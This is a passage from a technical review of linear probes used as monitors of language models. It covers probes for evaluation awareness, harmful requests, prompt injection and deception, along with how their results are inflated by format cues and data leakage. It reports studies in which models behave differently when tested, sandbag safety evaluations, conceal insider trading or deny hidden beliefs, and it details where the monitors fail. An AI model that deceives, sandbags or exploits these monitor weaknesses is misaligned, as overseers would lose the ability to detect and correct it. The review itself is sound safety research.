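In the usual training data, context c and format f always agree, so only the sum of their weights, α + β, affects the probe's scores. A probe with α = 0.9 and β = 0.1 gives the same scores there as one with α = 0.1 and β = 0.9. When c and f disagree, the first probe classifies every prompt correctly and the second classifies every prompt incorrectly. These errors show that the second probe gives format more weight than context, but not that it ignores context. Evaluation and ordinary prompts in the same format have scores that differ by 2α, so comparing them measures α.

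### Probes for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. A model with this ability might behave better during the test, which would make safety evaluations misleading. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for it in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using six sets of training data. They built their main probe from questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" They used the difference between the average activations for the answers "Yes" and "No" as the probe's direction.

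Nguyen and colleagues tested the probe on prompts labelled as testing or deployment in the Situational Awareness Dataset. Its AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness.

Two details weaken this conclusion. A probe trained to tell whether simple factual statements are true, a task unrelated to evaluation, reached 0.795 on the same prompts. The researchers also chose each trained probe's layer from 80 candidates by its score on this dataset, but tested the random directions only at the layer already chosen.

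The main probe's training questions did not contrast benchmarks with chats, so the probe could not have learned that difference directly from them. But further tests compared benchmark questions with real user requests, which again differ in both format and context. The probe misclassified some user requests as tests when their format resembled that of questions from a mathematics benchmark.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts that differ in whether the model is talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. The direction derived from these pairs separated user chats from an honesty benchmark in six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The prompts within each training pair differ little in format, but the user chats and benchmark prompts differ in both format and context.

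In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) started with a probe trained on benchmark questions and chat requests, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Devbunova then added the two missing combinations, evaluation prompts in conversational form and ordinary requests in benchmark form. The evaluation prompts were the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a dataset that tests reasoning about conversations. For the ordinary requests, another language model rewrote chat requests as multiple-choice or structured word problems. Devbunova trained a second probe on all four groups. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

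| Prompts | Intended label | Standard training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Chat requests | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Opening lines from MuTual | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe follows format on both of the missing combinations, with nearly the same results at every reported layer between 8 and 31. Tone does not explain these results, because the probe still classified almost none of the chat requests as evaluation when they were rewritten in a formal, academic style without the benchmark layout.

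Devbunova also controlled for length in the standard training data. Benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the original chat requests only 113, so Devbunova selected chat requests that matched the benchmark questions in length.

Another check was to remove answers that the rewriting model had added by mistake. This raised the share of multiple-choice rewrites that the standard probe classified as evaluation from 55–70% to 94–95%. The added answers had probably made the rewrites look less like real benchmark questions, which don't give the answer. Without the cleanup, the probe would have seemed less dependent on format than it was.

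The labels describe where a prompt came from, which may differ from what a model could reasonably infer. A chat request rewritten as a question with four answer options looks like a test, and a model that recognises tests might treat it as one. The opening line of a dialogue may give no sign that it comes from an evaluation dataset. The standard probe's errors show that it does not track a prompt's origin, but it could still be reading the model's own classification of the prompt, if that classification depends mostly on format.

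### Whether training on all four groups fixes the problem

The probe trained on all four groups was tested on a held-out 20% of the same four datasets, so it could succeed by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. The test therefore doesn't establish Devbunova's conclusion that the probe learned the underlying concept.

A linear probe can easily fit the labels by recognising the four datasets. If each dataset forms a compact cluster of activations, and the four cluster centres do not lie in one plane, a flat boundary can separate the clusters under any assignment of labels. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the centres are very unlikely to lie in one plane. A useful control would be to train a probe to distinguish benchmark questions and chat requests from the other two groups. Neither context nor format alone defines this grouping, so a high score would show that a probe can score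 well just by recognising datasets.

Prompt length could also help the probe, because evaluation prompts tend to be shorter within each format. The benchmark questions are slightly shorter than the rewritten requests, and the MuTual lines are shorter than the chat requests. In the standard training data, by contrast, the two groups have matching lengths.

Devbunova also tried the probe on AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests used to test models. The probe classified none of the 920 prompts as evaluation. The model may have had no reason to see them as tests, since a malicious user could write similar requests, but the result gives no evidence that the probe can detect evaluation outside its four training datasets. A stronger test would use new benchmarks and new conversations in the same four combinations.

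Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used Devbunova's crossed data to test whether models can identify evaluation prompts when asked directly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.644 on ordinary transcripts but 0.491 on the crossed data, where the best of 32 model runs reached only 0.622. Across models, performance on the two datasets did not correlate significantly, so the two tests probably measure different abilities.

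They also trained probes on questions about evaluation, as Nguyen and colleagues had done, and tested them on the crossed data in ten Gemma models. The best layers scored between 0.63 and 0.75, but these figures are inflated because the layers were picked by their test scores. The average across layers was 0.46 to 0.60.

Even without that problem, a probe could score 0.75 while giving format more weight than context. Suppose the four groups are equally large and there is no noise. A probe that reads only format then scores 0.5. If it also gives context a small positive weight, it ranks evaluation prompts above ordinary ones within each format and scores 0.75, although it still misclassifies both missing combinations. The real groups differ in size, so these reference values are approximate.

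In a further experiment, Nayan and colleagues trained a probe on original prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset and tested it on rewritten versions of held-out prompts. The probe's AUROC stayed at or above 0.98, while the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's own answers fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%. They take this as evidence of an internal representation that does not depend on surface format. But the rewrites added the same text to every prompt, such as a request for an answer in a particular format. This preserved any original difference in format between evaluation and deployment prompts, so a probe that relied on that difference could also have kept its score.

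### Probes for harmful requests

Developers can use probes to flag harmful requests with little extra computation, because the model already computes the activations. But a probe may learn the vocabulary or phrasing of one harmful dataset instead of harmfulness. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training each probe on one harmless and one harmful dataset.

Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets. The researchers then tested probes trained with Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, on three new datasets. The table gives accuracy for two of the seven models.

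| Model | Harmful training data | Held out | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

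Each new dataset contains only one class and the threshold stays at its training value, so accuracy on HarmBench is the share of prompts that the probe flags. Part of the collapse in accuracy could therefore come from a shift in scores, which a new threshold would correct.

However, a uniform fall in scores cannot explain the whole pattern. It would make false alarms rarer, but the 8B model's BeaverTailsEval probe flagged 14% of Dolly's harmless prompts after making almost no errors on held-out data. At this threshold, the 70B model's ForbiddenQuestions probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts (5.4%) than of HarmBench's harmful ones (0.5%).

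The network itself seems to have the information needed to recognize harmful prompts. When Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench were harmful, the models classified 96.5–99.8% of them correctly.

The source labels may have been too easy to predict from shallow cues. A probe reached 97.9% on held-out data even after the first layer of the 8B Llama model. One possible cue is sentence form, since Alpaca consists largely of instructions, ForbiddenQuestions of questions, and AdvBench of instructions. A probe that associated questions with harm would miss most of AdvBench. Testing the probe on harmful and harmless prompts in both forms would show whether it relied on sentence form.

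Wang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on counts of words and short phrases. Its accuracy on held-out prompts ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%. Vocabulary alone is therefore nearly enough to solve the original task, although this does not prove that the probes relied on it.

### Removing the harm and keeping the wording

To test for such cues directly, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct label for these cleaned prompts is harmless. GPT-4o then paraphrased them to change their sentence patterns.

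With Llama-3.1-8B and AdvBench, the probe correctly classified only 20.6% of the cleaned prompts but 96.0% of the paraphrased ones. The table shows the share of prompts that the probe flagged as harmful. The results do not cover every combination of conditions.

| Wording | Harmful content | Harmless content |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence pattern | Nearly all | 79.4% |
| Paraphrased | Not tested | 4.0% |

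The high rate for cleaned prompts is good evidence that the probe responds to something other than harm. Sentence pattern is a plausible explanation, but the replacement words were also supposed to look or sound like the originals, so some cleaned prompts may still have resembled harmful ones in ways other than grammar.

The probes' recovery on paraphrased harmless prompts is harder to interpret without results for paraphrased harmful prompts. These probes also classified most harmful prompts from new datasets as harmless, so they may classify almost any unfamiliar wording as harmless. If they flagged the paraphrased harmful prompts, that would show they also respond to harmful content. If they missed them, their success on the harmless ones would be weak evidence that they can recognise harm.

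Individual words can also cause errors. XSTest includes harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40–80% of these questions as harmful. Harmless questions with alarming words are another combination missing from the training data, where words such as "kill" appear mostly in the harmful half.

### Matched requests and the threshold

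In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) paired harmful requests with legitimate ones on the same topic. One request in a pair might be for help deploying malware, and the other for help analysing it after an attack. Schwarz trained probes on AdvBench and Alpaca in five models, then tested them without changes on 70 such pairs.

The probes' AUROC fell from 0.996–0.999 on the broad source task to 0.70–0.86 on the pairs. At the original thresholds, the probes flagged 69–99% of the legitimate requests. Schwarz then chose new thresholds using some pairs and tested them on others. The average of the two error rates was still 23–33%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the shifted thresholds were only part of the problem.

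Text classifiers based on words or character sequences did worse, falling from 0.98–0.99 to 0.54–0.57, so the activation probes must have picked up some information that these classifiers missed. Probes trained on the pairs themselves reached 0.98 or more in the three models tested. But text classifiers trained on the pairs also reached about 0.95, so the language models and the review process that produced the pairs had left new vocabulary cues in them. The scores of the probes trained on the pairs may partly reflect those cues.

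Schwarz's original probes flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless questions in XSTest, far fewer than Wang and colleagues' probes did, so frequent false alarms on XSTest are not inevitable. The two studies used different training data, thresholds and ways of combining activations across tokens. The matched pairs show that a low false-alarm rate on XSTest does not guarantee good performance on other harmless requests.

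### Training on more varied data

Correctness probes transferred best from varied source data, and probes for harmful inputs seem to benefit from it too. One such input is a prompt injection, which hides instructions for a model in material it reads, such as a web page. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), probes trained on one conversation template flagged 30–55% of plain-text attacks in new applications, while probes trained on six templates flagged 51–81%. The share flagged also depends on the threshold, but the improvement suggests that the probes trained on one template had partly learned its layout.

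Harm probes also transfer reasonably well after training on many datasets. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) used 13 datasets of chats, harmful requests and prompt injections, and tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC on HarmBench was 0.81. It rose to 0.91 when, before reading the activation, they added a short instruction to classify the input. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged at most 29% of HarmBench in the same model, but that figure depends on a fixed threshold, so it cannot be compared directly with AUROC.

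Across the datasets, an instruction to label the input "A" or "B" helped about as much as one to label it malicious or benign, so the improvement did not depend on mentioning harm. David and Fomin suggest that asking the model to classify an input makes it represent harmful inputs from different sources more similarly. In Gemma, the AUROC for transfer to a source left out of training rose from 0.74 to 0.93 with the instruction.

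Even with varied training data, transfer is worse than ordinary held-out performance. David and Fomin cite earlier work by Fomin in which classifiers for malicious prompts had an AUROC 0.08–0.16 lower on datasets left out of training than in ordinary cross-validation. Their own tests compare harmful prompts from each dataset with one shared pool of harmless prompts. The harmful and harmless prompts can therefore differ in format as well as harmfulness, so a high score does not show that the probe reads harmfulness alone.

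Schwarz's matched pairs are a stricter test of whether broader training data helps. Probes fitted to about 3,000 requests from 43 categories reached an AUROC of 0.94–0.97 on the pairs without using any of their labels. With thresholds set on separate data from the same broad collection, the probes detected 87–97% of the harmful requests and flagged 13–26% of the legitimate ones. But Schwarz also changed how the probes combined activations, corrected for their variance and formatted the prompts, so the broader training data may not account for all of the improvement.

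Developers also need varied harmless prompts when they set the threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that detect misuse of Google's Gemini models. The validation and test sets both include harmless prompts likely to cause false alarms, but those in the validation set are unrelated to coding, while those in the test set are all about coding. A threshold that works only for the harmless prompts used to choose it will therefore produce errors on the test set.

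## Dataset leakage and text-only baselines

Even a well-chosen pair of tasks gives a misleading result if there is leakage, meaning that information about the answers reaches the probe or its designer by an unintended route. Leakage can distort either of the two scores that make up the transfer gap. Overlap between the source and target data raises the zero-shot score and makes the gap look too small, while overlap between the target's training and test sets raises the target-trained score and makes the gap look too large.

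### Shared entities, templates and near-copies

Suppose a researcher trains a correctness probe on questions about scientists' prizes and tests it on questions about their universities. If both sets cover the same people, and the model tends to be wrong about some of them, the probe can learn to recognise those people and predict an error whenever they appear.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such overlap within ScientistQA, which has several questions about each person. A small neural network trained on Llama activations to detect correct answers reached an AUROC of 0.90 when the questions were split at random, but 0.73 or 0.77 (the paper gives both figures) when all questions about a person were kept on the same side of the split. The two results were also averaged over different kinds of split, which may explain part of the difference.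 If a probe from another dataset scored 0.70 on ScientistQA, the transfer gap would be 0.20 with the random split and 0.03 or 0.07 with the split by person.

To check a split by entity, researchers can compare the lists of entities in each set. *IRC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models identify an entity from a description that does not name it, does this for its training, development and test sets and finds no overlap.

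Questions built from the same template should also be kept together when the data is split. The 784 questions in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* came from 21 templated files, and an automated audit of 400 of the questions found 63 groups of near-duplicates. A random split can put near-duplicates in both the training and test sets. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, avoided this when testing harm probes on XSTest by grouping each type of harmless question with the harmful questions that use the same alarming words and holding out whole groups.

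Near-copies can also lower a score. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained probes to detect when a passage contradicts a model's memory. Each example came in two versions, one with a conflict and one without. A random split often put one version in the training set and the other, nearly identical but with the opposite label, in the test set. Accuracy at layer 8 was 24% with this split and rose to 56% when Yen kept both versions in the same set. A held-out score far below chance is therefore a reason to look for paired examples.

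*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), a study of removing facts from language models, finds exact duplicates by converting prompts and answers to a standard form and comparing their hashes, which are short codes computed from the text. Changing a single word changes the hash, so finding paraphrases also requires comparing meaning.

### Labels written into the text

One of the probes in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* predicts whether a question is about events after the model's training data ends. Nearly all such questions name a year, and classifiers given only features of the text were right 94–95% of the time, compared with 98% for the probe. The probe would probably transfer to any other dataset whose questions name years, whatever else it had learned.

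A response can reveal the label even more directly. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to the user. In one dataset the user insists on a false claim, and in the other on an opinion. The probes read the activation at the end of the conversation, after the model has either given in or held its ground. In the paper's examples from both datasets, Gemma begins with "Okay, I understand you disagree" when it holds its ground, and tells the user "you're right" or something close to it when it gives in. A probe could transfer between the datasets by recognising these phrases.

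Reading the activation before the response starts prevents this leakage. If the text has to stay, researchers can search it for the answer, but searches for exact matches miss many cases. *IRC-Bench* removed 25 of 25,161 candidate texts because they contained one of the entity's known names. When GPT-4o checked 500 candidates by a broader standard, it marked 34 as possibly revealing the answer.

### A shared writer, or an origin that matches the label

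In both sycophancy datasets, GPT-5-mini wrote the opening exchange, the user then objected with one of the same ten phrases, and GPT-5 assigned the labels. A shared style doesn't matter if it is equally common under both labels. But if a model gives in more often after "That's incorrect, and I'm sure of it" than after "That's not correct", the choice of phrase predicts the label in both datasets.

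| Model | Test data | Transferred probe | Target-trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.61 | 0.92 |

Baez and colleagues conclude from these AUROCs and from steering experiments that Gemma represents the two kinds of sycophancy similarly and Llama represents them more separately. Both models received the same opening exchanges and objections, so having the same writer for both datasets is not enough to produce good transfer. Gemma's own stock phrases are a more likely alternative explanation for its high scores. A third dataset, written by people or by another model and with different objections, would test whether the probes rely on the writer's habits.

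Sometimes an example's source nearly determines its label. Yen had Qwen2.5-7B split biographies into single claims. Some biographies contained an altered year, which the model sometimes corrected from memory. Others were vague, so the model sometimes added details. Yen could not use a comparison between corrections and additions, because 157 of the 158 additions came from the vague biographies, and a probe could have told the two apart by recognising the type of biography.

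Researchers can check for this by testing whether the probe separates items with the same label but different origins. Among claims faithful to the text, Yen's transferred probe separated the two types of biography with an AUROC of 0.86 at layer 19. Yen therefore also used a matched comparison within the altered biographies, between 108 claims that restored the true year and 62 that copied the false one.

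### Choices made by looking at target scores

The matched comparison also shows how much the choice of layer can matter. The same method, trained on the same source data, gave these results:

| Layer | AUROC on the matched comparison |
|---|---|
| 28, the best on the target | 0.98 |
| 20, chosen on source data | 0.63 |
| 22 | 0.53 |

Yen compared the probe with random directions, 95% of which scored between 0.09 and 0.91 at layer 28. With a range this wide, choosing a direction's sign after seeing its score can also inflate the result substantially. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, flipping every random direction that scores below 0.5 raises the average to about 0.67. After a correction for testing 21 layers, the probe beat the random directions only at layer 28, and it no longer did so when Yen drew the random directions to match how the claims' activations vary. A score of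 0.98 was therefore weak evidence that the probe had found a shared mechanism.

Selection does not always have such a large effect. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, choosing the best layer after shuffling the labels gave probes an advantage over a text classifier that averaged 0.6 percentage points and reached 1.3 points at the 95th percentile. Selection alone could therefore explain a one-point advantage on the real labels, but not a ten-point one.

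Adjusting the threshold is just as tempting. Tsatsos set a threshold that flagged 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, but it flagged only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench. Choosing a new threshold on OR-Bench would count as adaptation.

Test data can also leak through hand-written features. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes a data-analysis agent whose list of key phrases included some that its developers could only have taken from the test set. They deleted the phrases but acknowledged that this did not make the test clean again. The same applies to a probe whose designer has revised its features after seeing target scores.

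Researchers can prevent this leakage by choosing the layer, threshold, sign and features using only source data. Tsatsos chose each layer using only the groups of questions in the training set. Tong and colleagues trained their detectors on ScientistQA and used the labels of new questions about athletes, musicians and buildings only to compute the final scores. Researchers who need to look at target scores while developing a method can hold back a third task and test on it once, after making all their choices.

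### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Shuffling the training labels tests whether a probing procedure produces high scores even when the labels are meaningless. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe for ten emotions reached 63.6% accuracy with the real labels and 10.6% with shuffled ones, where guessing gives 10%. Yet a classifier given only the words reached 54.6%. Shuffling could not have revealed this, because it breaks the labels' link to the words as well as their link to the emotions.

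The random labels that Hewitt and Liang used are a more demanding version, called a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. The word "run" might always count as an adverb. They then define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On activations from the first layer of ELMo, an older language model, they found:

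| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe scored slightly lower on ELMo's second layer, at 96.6, but its selectivity rose to 31.4 because word identity was harder to read there.

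A control task measures how well a probe can memorise but does not detect a confound. A probe that reads only association might score 98% on the city statements and 50% on random labels, for a selectivity of 48 points. A probe that reads truth would get the same result, because random labels are unrelated to either property.

A researcher could also adapt the method to test a split by giving each person in ScientistQA one random label for all questions about them and training a probe to predict it. If accuracy on the test set rises clearly above 50%, the split allows the probe to succeed by recognising people.

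### What a text-only score shows

Researchers can detect a confound in the wording by training a classifier on the text alone. A common method, TF-IDF, turns each text into a list of numbers, one per word in the vocabulary. Each number is the word's count in that text, scaled down for words found in most texts. A simple classifier then learns a weight for each word.

Baez and colleagues' text classifiers scored nearly as high as their probes on held-out data from the same dataset. For Gemma, the classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.97 on factual sycophancy and 0.91 on opinions, which are 0.01 and 0.02 below the probes. For Llama, they reached 0.88 and 0.84, which are 0.03 and 0.08 below.

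Gemma may still have a variable for sycophancy even though a text-only baseline scores 0.97. A probe would score about 0.98 on this data whether the network represented giving in or only the phrase "you're right." Distinguishing the two would require responses in which the phrase and the behaviour don't occur together, such as "You're right that many people believe this, but it is false."

The margin was wider in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (Raimondi and Gabbrielli, 2026), which classified questions by the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, from remembering a fact to creating something new. Guessing gives 16.7% accuracy, TF-IDF reached 73%, and the probes reached about 90%. Of every 100 questions, TF-IDF got 27 wrong, and the probes must have classified at least 17 of those correctly.

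Raimondi and Gabbrielli take this as evidence that the activations hold more than surface wording. But verbs such as "list" and "design" often reveal the level. A language model already represents "enumerate" and "list" as similar in meaning, while TF-IDF has to learn each verb from about 940 training questions. The probes probably also read some of the phrasing, because they confused "Apply" with "Create", two levels that are far apart but often share imperative phrasing.

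When a probe reads only the prompt, the network has computed the activations from that prompt, so they cannot contain information about the input that the prompt lacks. A text baseline therefore measures how well shallow cues predict the labels, and the result depends on how good the baseline is. On XSTest, Tsatsos got an AUROC of 0.51 from prompt length, 0.68 from single words and 0.73 from short sequences of characters. Reporting only the word classifier would have overstated the probes' advantage by 0.05.

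### Testing the text baseline across tasks

Researchers should also train the text classifier on the source dataset and test it on the target. If the classifier transfers as well as the probe, the probe's transfer gives no reason to infer an internal variable. Baez and colleagues report text classifier scores only within each dataset. If the text classifiers for Gemma also reached about 0.9 when transferred, the probes' success would be poor evidence for a shared representation of sycophancy.

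Tsatsos ran this comparison with classifiers trained on XSTest. The OR-Bench test includes harmless prompts that sound harmful, so it is hard to do well by recognising alarming words. The table gives AUROC.

| Classifier | XSTest, held-out groups | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Best text classifier | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.90 | 0.70 |
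| Probe on Qwen2.5-32B | 0.93 | 0.84 |

On XSTest, the Llama probe clearly outperforms the text classifier. On OR-Bench, its advantage is only 0.03, which is within the uncertainty of the scores. The largest model's probe still has an advantage of 0.20, so it reads something that the text classifier misses. But it also flagged 29% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, so it responds partly to how a prompt sounds.

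Other probes have clearly outperformed text classifiers on new data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained a probe and a TF-IDF classifier on the same synthetic conversations, and the text classifier did much worse on the evaluation datasets. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' study, the text classifier did better on the source dataset, but the probe transferred better to most new datasets.

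A text classifier can also fail on a new task just because the words have changed. If it has learned that "kill" signals harm, that doesn't help when the new task uses "murder" instead. A probe may respond to both words because the network represents them similarly. It would then transfer better than the classifier, even if it were still detecting only alarming vocabulary. A classifier trained on another model's text embeddings is a stronger baseline because those embeddings also place words with similar meanings close together.

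## Deception probes tested on new kinds of lying

Developers want to use probes to detect when a language model deceives someone, including in situations they did not foresee. Models rarely deceive people unprompted, so researchers usually create the training examples, for instance by instructing a model to be dishonest. They then test the probe on deception that arises in another way, such as when a model protects a fictional employer. Deception is harder to define than the truth of a simple sentence, so a low transfer score can also reflect a difference between the training and test examples in what counts as deception.

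### Training on instructed dishonesty

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained logistic regression probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using two datasets. For one of them, they took many simple facts and inserted each as the model's answer twice, once with an instruction to act as an honest person and once with an instruction to act as a deceptive one. They discarded the activations at the last five tokens, so, as Natarajan, Jain and colleagues explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the training data includes "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the sentence true or false. The answers are identical in both classes, so their wording can't help the probe, but the instruction predicts the label perfectly.

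The other training set contains role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. The probe learns to predict which the model did.

The probe trained on instructions reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on new tasks. In one task the model conceals insider trading, and in another it deliberately does badly on a safety test (sandbagging). Neither task has much in common with statements about whales, so a shared topic probably doesn't explain the transfer.

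Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that the released code set this threshold differently from the published description. A response's score is the average over its tokens, but the code used the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all responses. Suppose 95 ordinary responses have 200 tokens each, five have four tokens each, and the short ones score highest. The short responses supply 20 of the 19,020 tokens, or about 0.1%. A threshold that 1% of tokens exceed can therefore be below the scores of all five short responses, and so flag 5% of responses instead of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues corrected the threshold, recall on the role-playing test set fell from 96% to 73.2%, while the AUROCs were unaffected.

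Natarajan and colleagues note that the probe also flagged some completely honest responses. They summarise work by Parrack and colleagues (2025), who found that such probes often flag fiction and harmless role-play. Levy (2024) concluded that similar classifiers mainly separate recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

### Lies and honest denials with the same wording

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) tested these probes on more kinds of lying with *Liars' Bench*, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses that four models wrote. A response counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it has no reason to lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on instructed honesty and dishonesty were close to chance on most of the seven datasets when the threshold was set to flag 1%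 of ordinary responses.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared transferred probes with probes trained on each dataset, using a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The table gives AUROC on four of the datasets for probes that use activations from two thirds of the way through the network.

| Dataset | What the model lies about | Transferred probe | Target-trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
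| Convincing Game | A fact about itself, such as whether it is an AI | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender Secret | Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The target-trained probes read activations after a follow-up question about whether the response was deceptive, while the transferred probe reads activations from the response. This difference does not explain the gaps, because a transferred probe that also read the follow-up scored only 0.12 to 0.55.

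Wording could explain the reversed score on the last dataset. Among Llama-3.3-70B's responses, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowing the answer, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest responses. Classifying every denial as a lie and every other response as honest gives an AUROC of 0.916, so a probe that did the opposite would get 0.084. The benchmark's own probe, at layer 20, scored 0.12.

When Al Zami and colleagues trained the same kind of probe at layer 40, its AUROC rose to 0.936. But it still caught none of the lies at the 1% threshold, and a probe that detected only denials would have almost the same AUROC. For a stricter test, they kept only the 78 lies and 112 honest responses that were exactly "I do not know the answer." The layer-40 probe scored 0.779 on these, while 97.5% of random directions scored below 0.733, so the probe detected something besides the wording of the response.

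The probe may have been detecting whether the model could answer the question. Al Zami and colleagues built a direction for this by comparing questions the model can answer with questions nobody can, each followed by the same denial. On the identical denials, this direction scored 0.793 in Llama and 0.840 in the Mistral model. It scored barely higher than random directions in a Qwen model and no higher in a Gemma model, where there were only 34 lies. When every response is a denial, lies differ from honest responses only in that the model can answer the question, so this direction would work here even if the network had no variable for lying.

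Some of the benchmark's lies may also be mislabelled. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for Llama's responses in Harm-Pressure Choice. It disagreed with the key for 34% of responses labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If every disagreement meant a wrong label, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only (0.66 + 0.87) / 2, or 0.765. The real effect is uncertain, because a response can contradict Llama's belief even when the answer key is wrong.

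For Gender Secret, Kretschmar and colleagues fine-tuned models to assume the user was a certain gender but deny knowing it. Cooney and colleagues tested one of these models, which had learned to assume the user was male, on new questions where gender matters indirectly, such as translations into a language that marks it. The model assumed the user was male only 49% of the time, so its denials may be a learned reply rather than a lie about something it believes.

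Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that mention a hidden belief or behaviour in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. Probes built with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method had a median AUROC of 0.91 on instructed lies in the original models and 0.75 on lies in the fine-tuned ones. The AUROC was also low, at 0.68, when the researchers only prompted one of the original models to conceal the user's gender, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the drop.

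### Role-play and obedience

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. The dataset contains 8,916 responses, half of them from the models' ordinary assistant role. A response counts as a lie if it contradicts what the same model says as an assistant.

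They tested eight earlier linear probes, which they treat as differing mainly in training data. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the probes also read different tokens and layers. The table gives AUROC for some of the probes on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Training data | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
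| Role-play with a reason to deceive (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements as chat responses | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict facts in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Statements and instructed wrong answers (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

With the original prompts, every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true answer follows an ordinary one, so a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. For the next column, the researchers inserted both the true and the false answers after the persona prompt. The probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest then dropped below chance. The two earlier probes that changed least were trained on data in which the prompt does not reveal the label.

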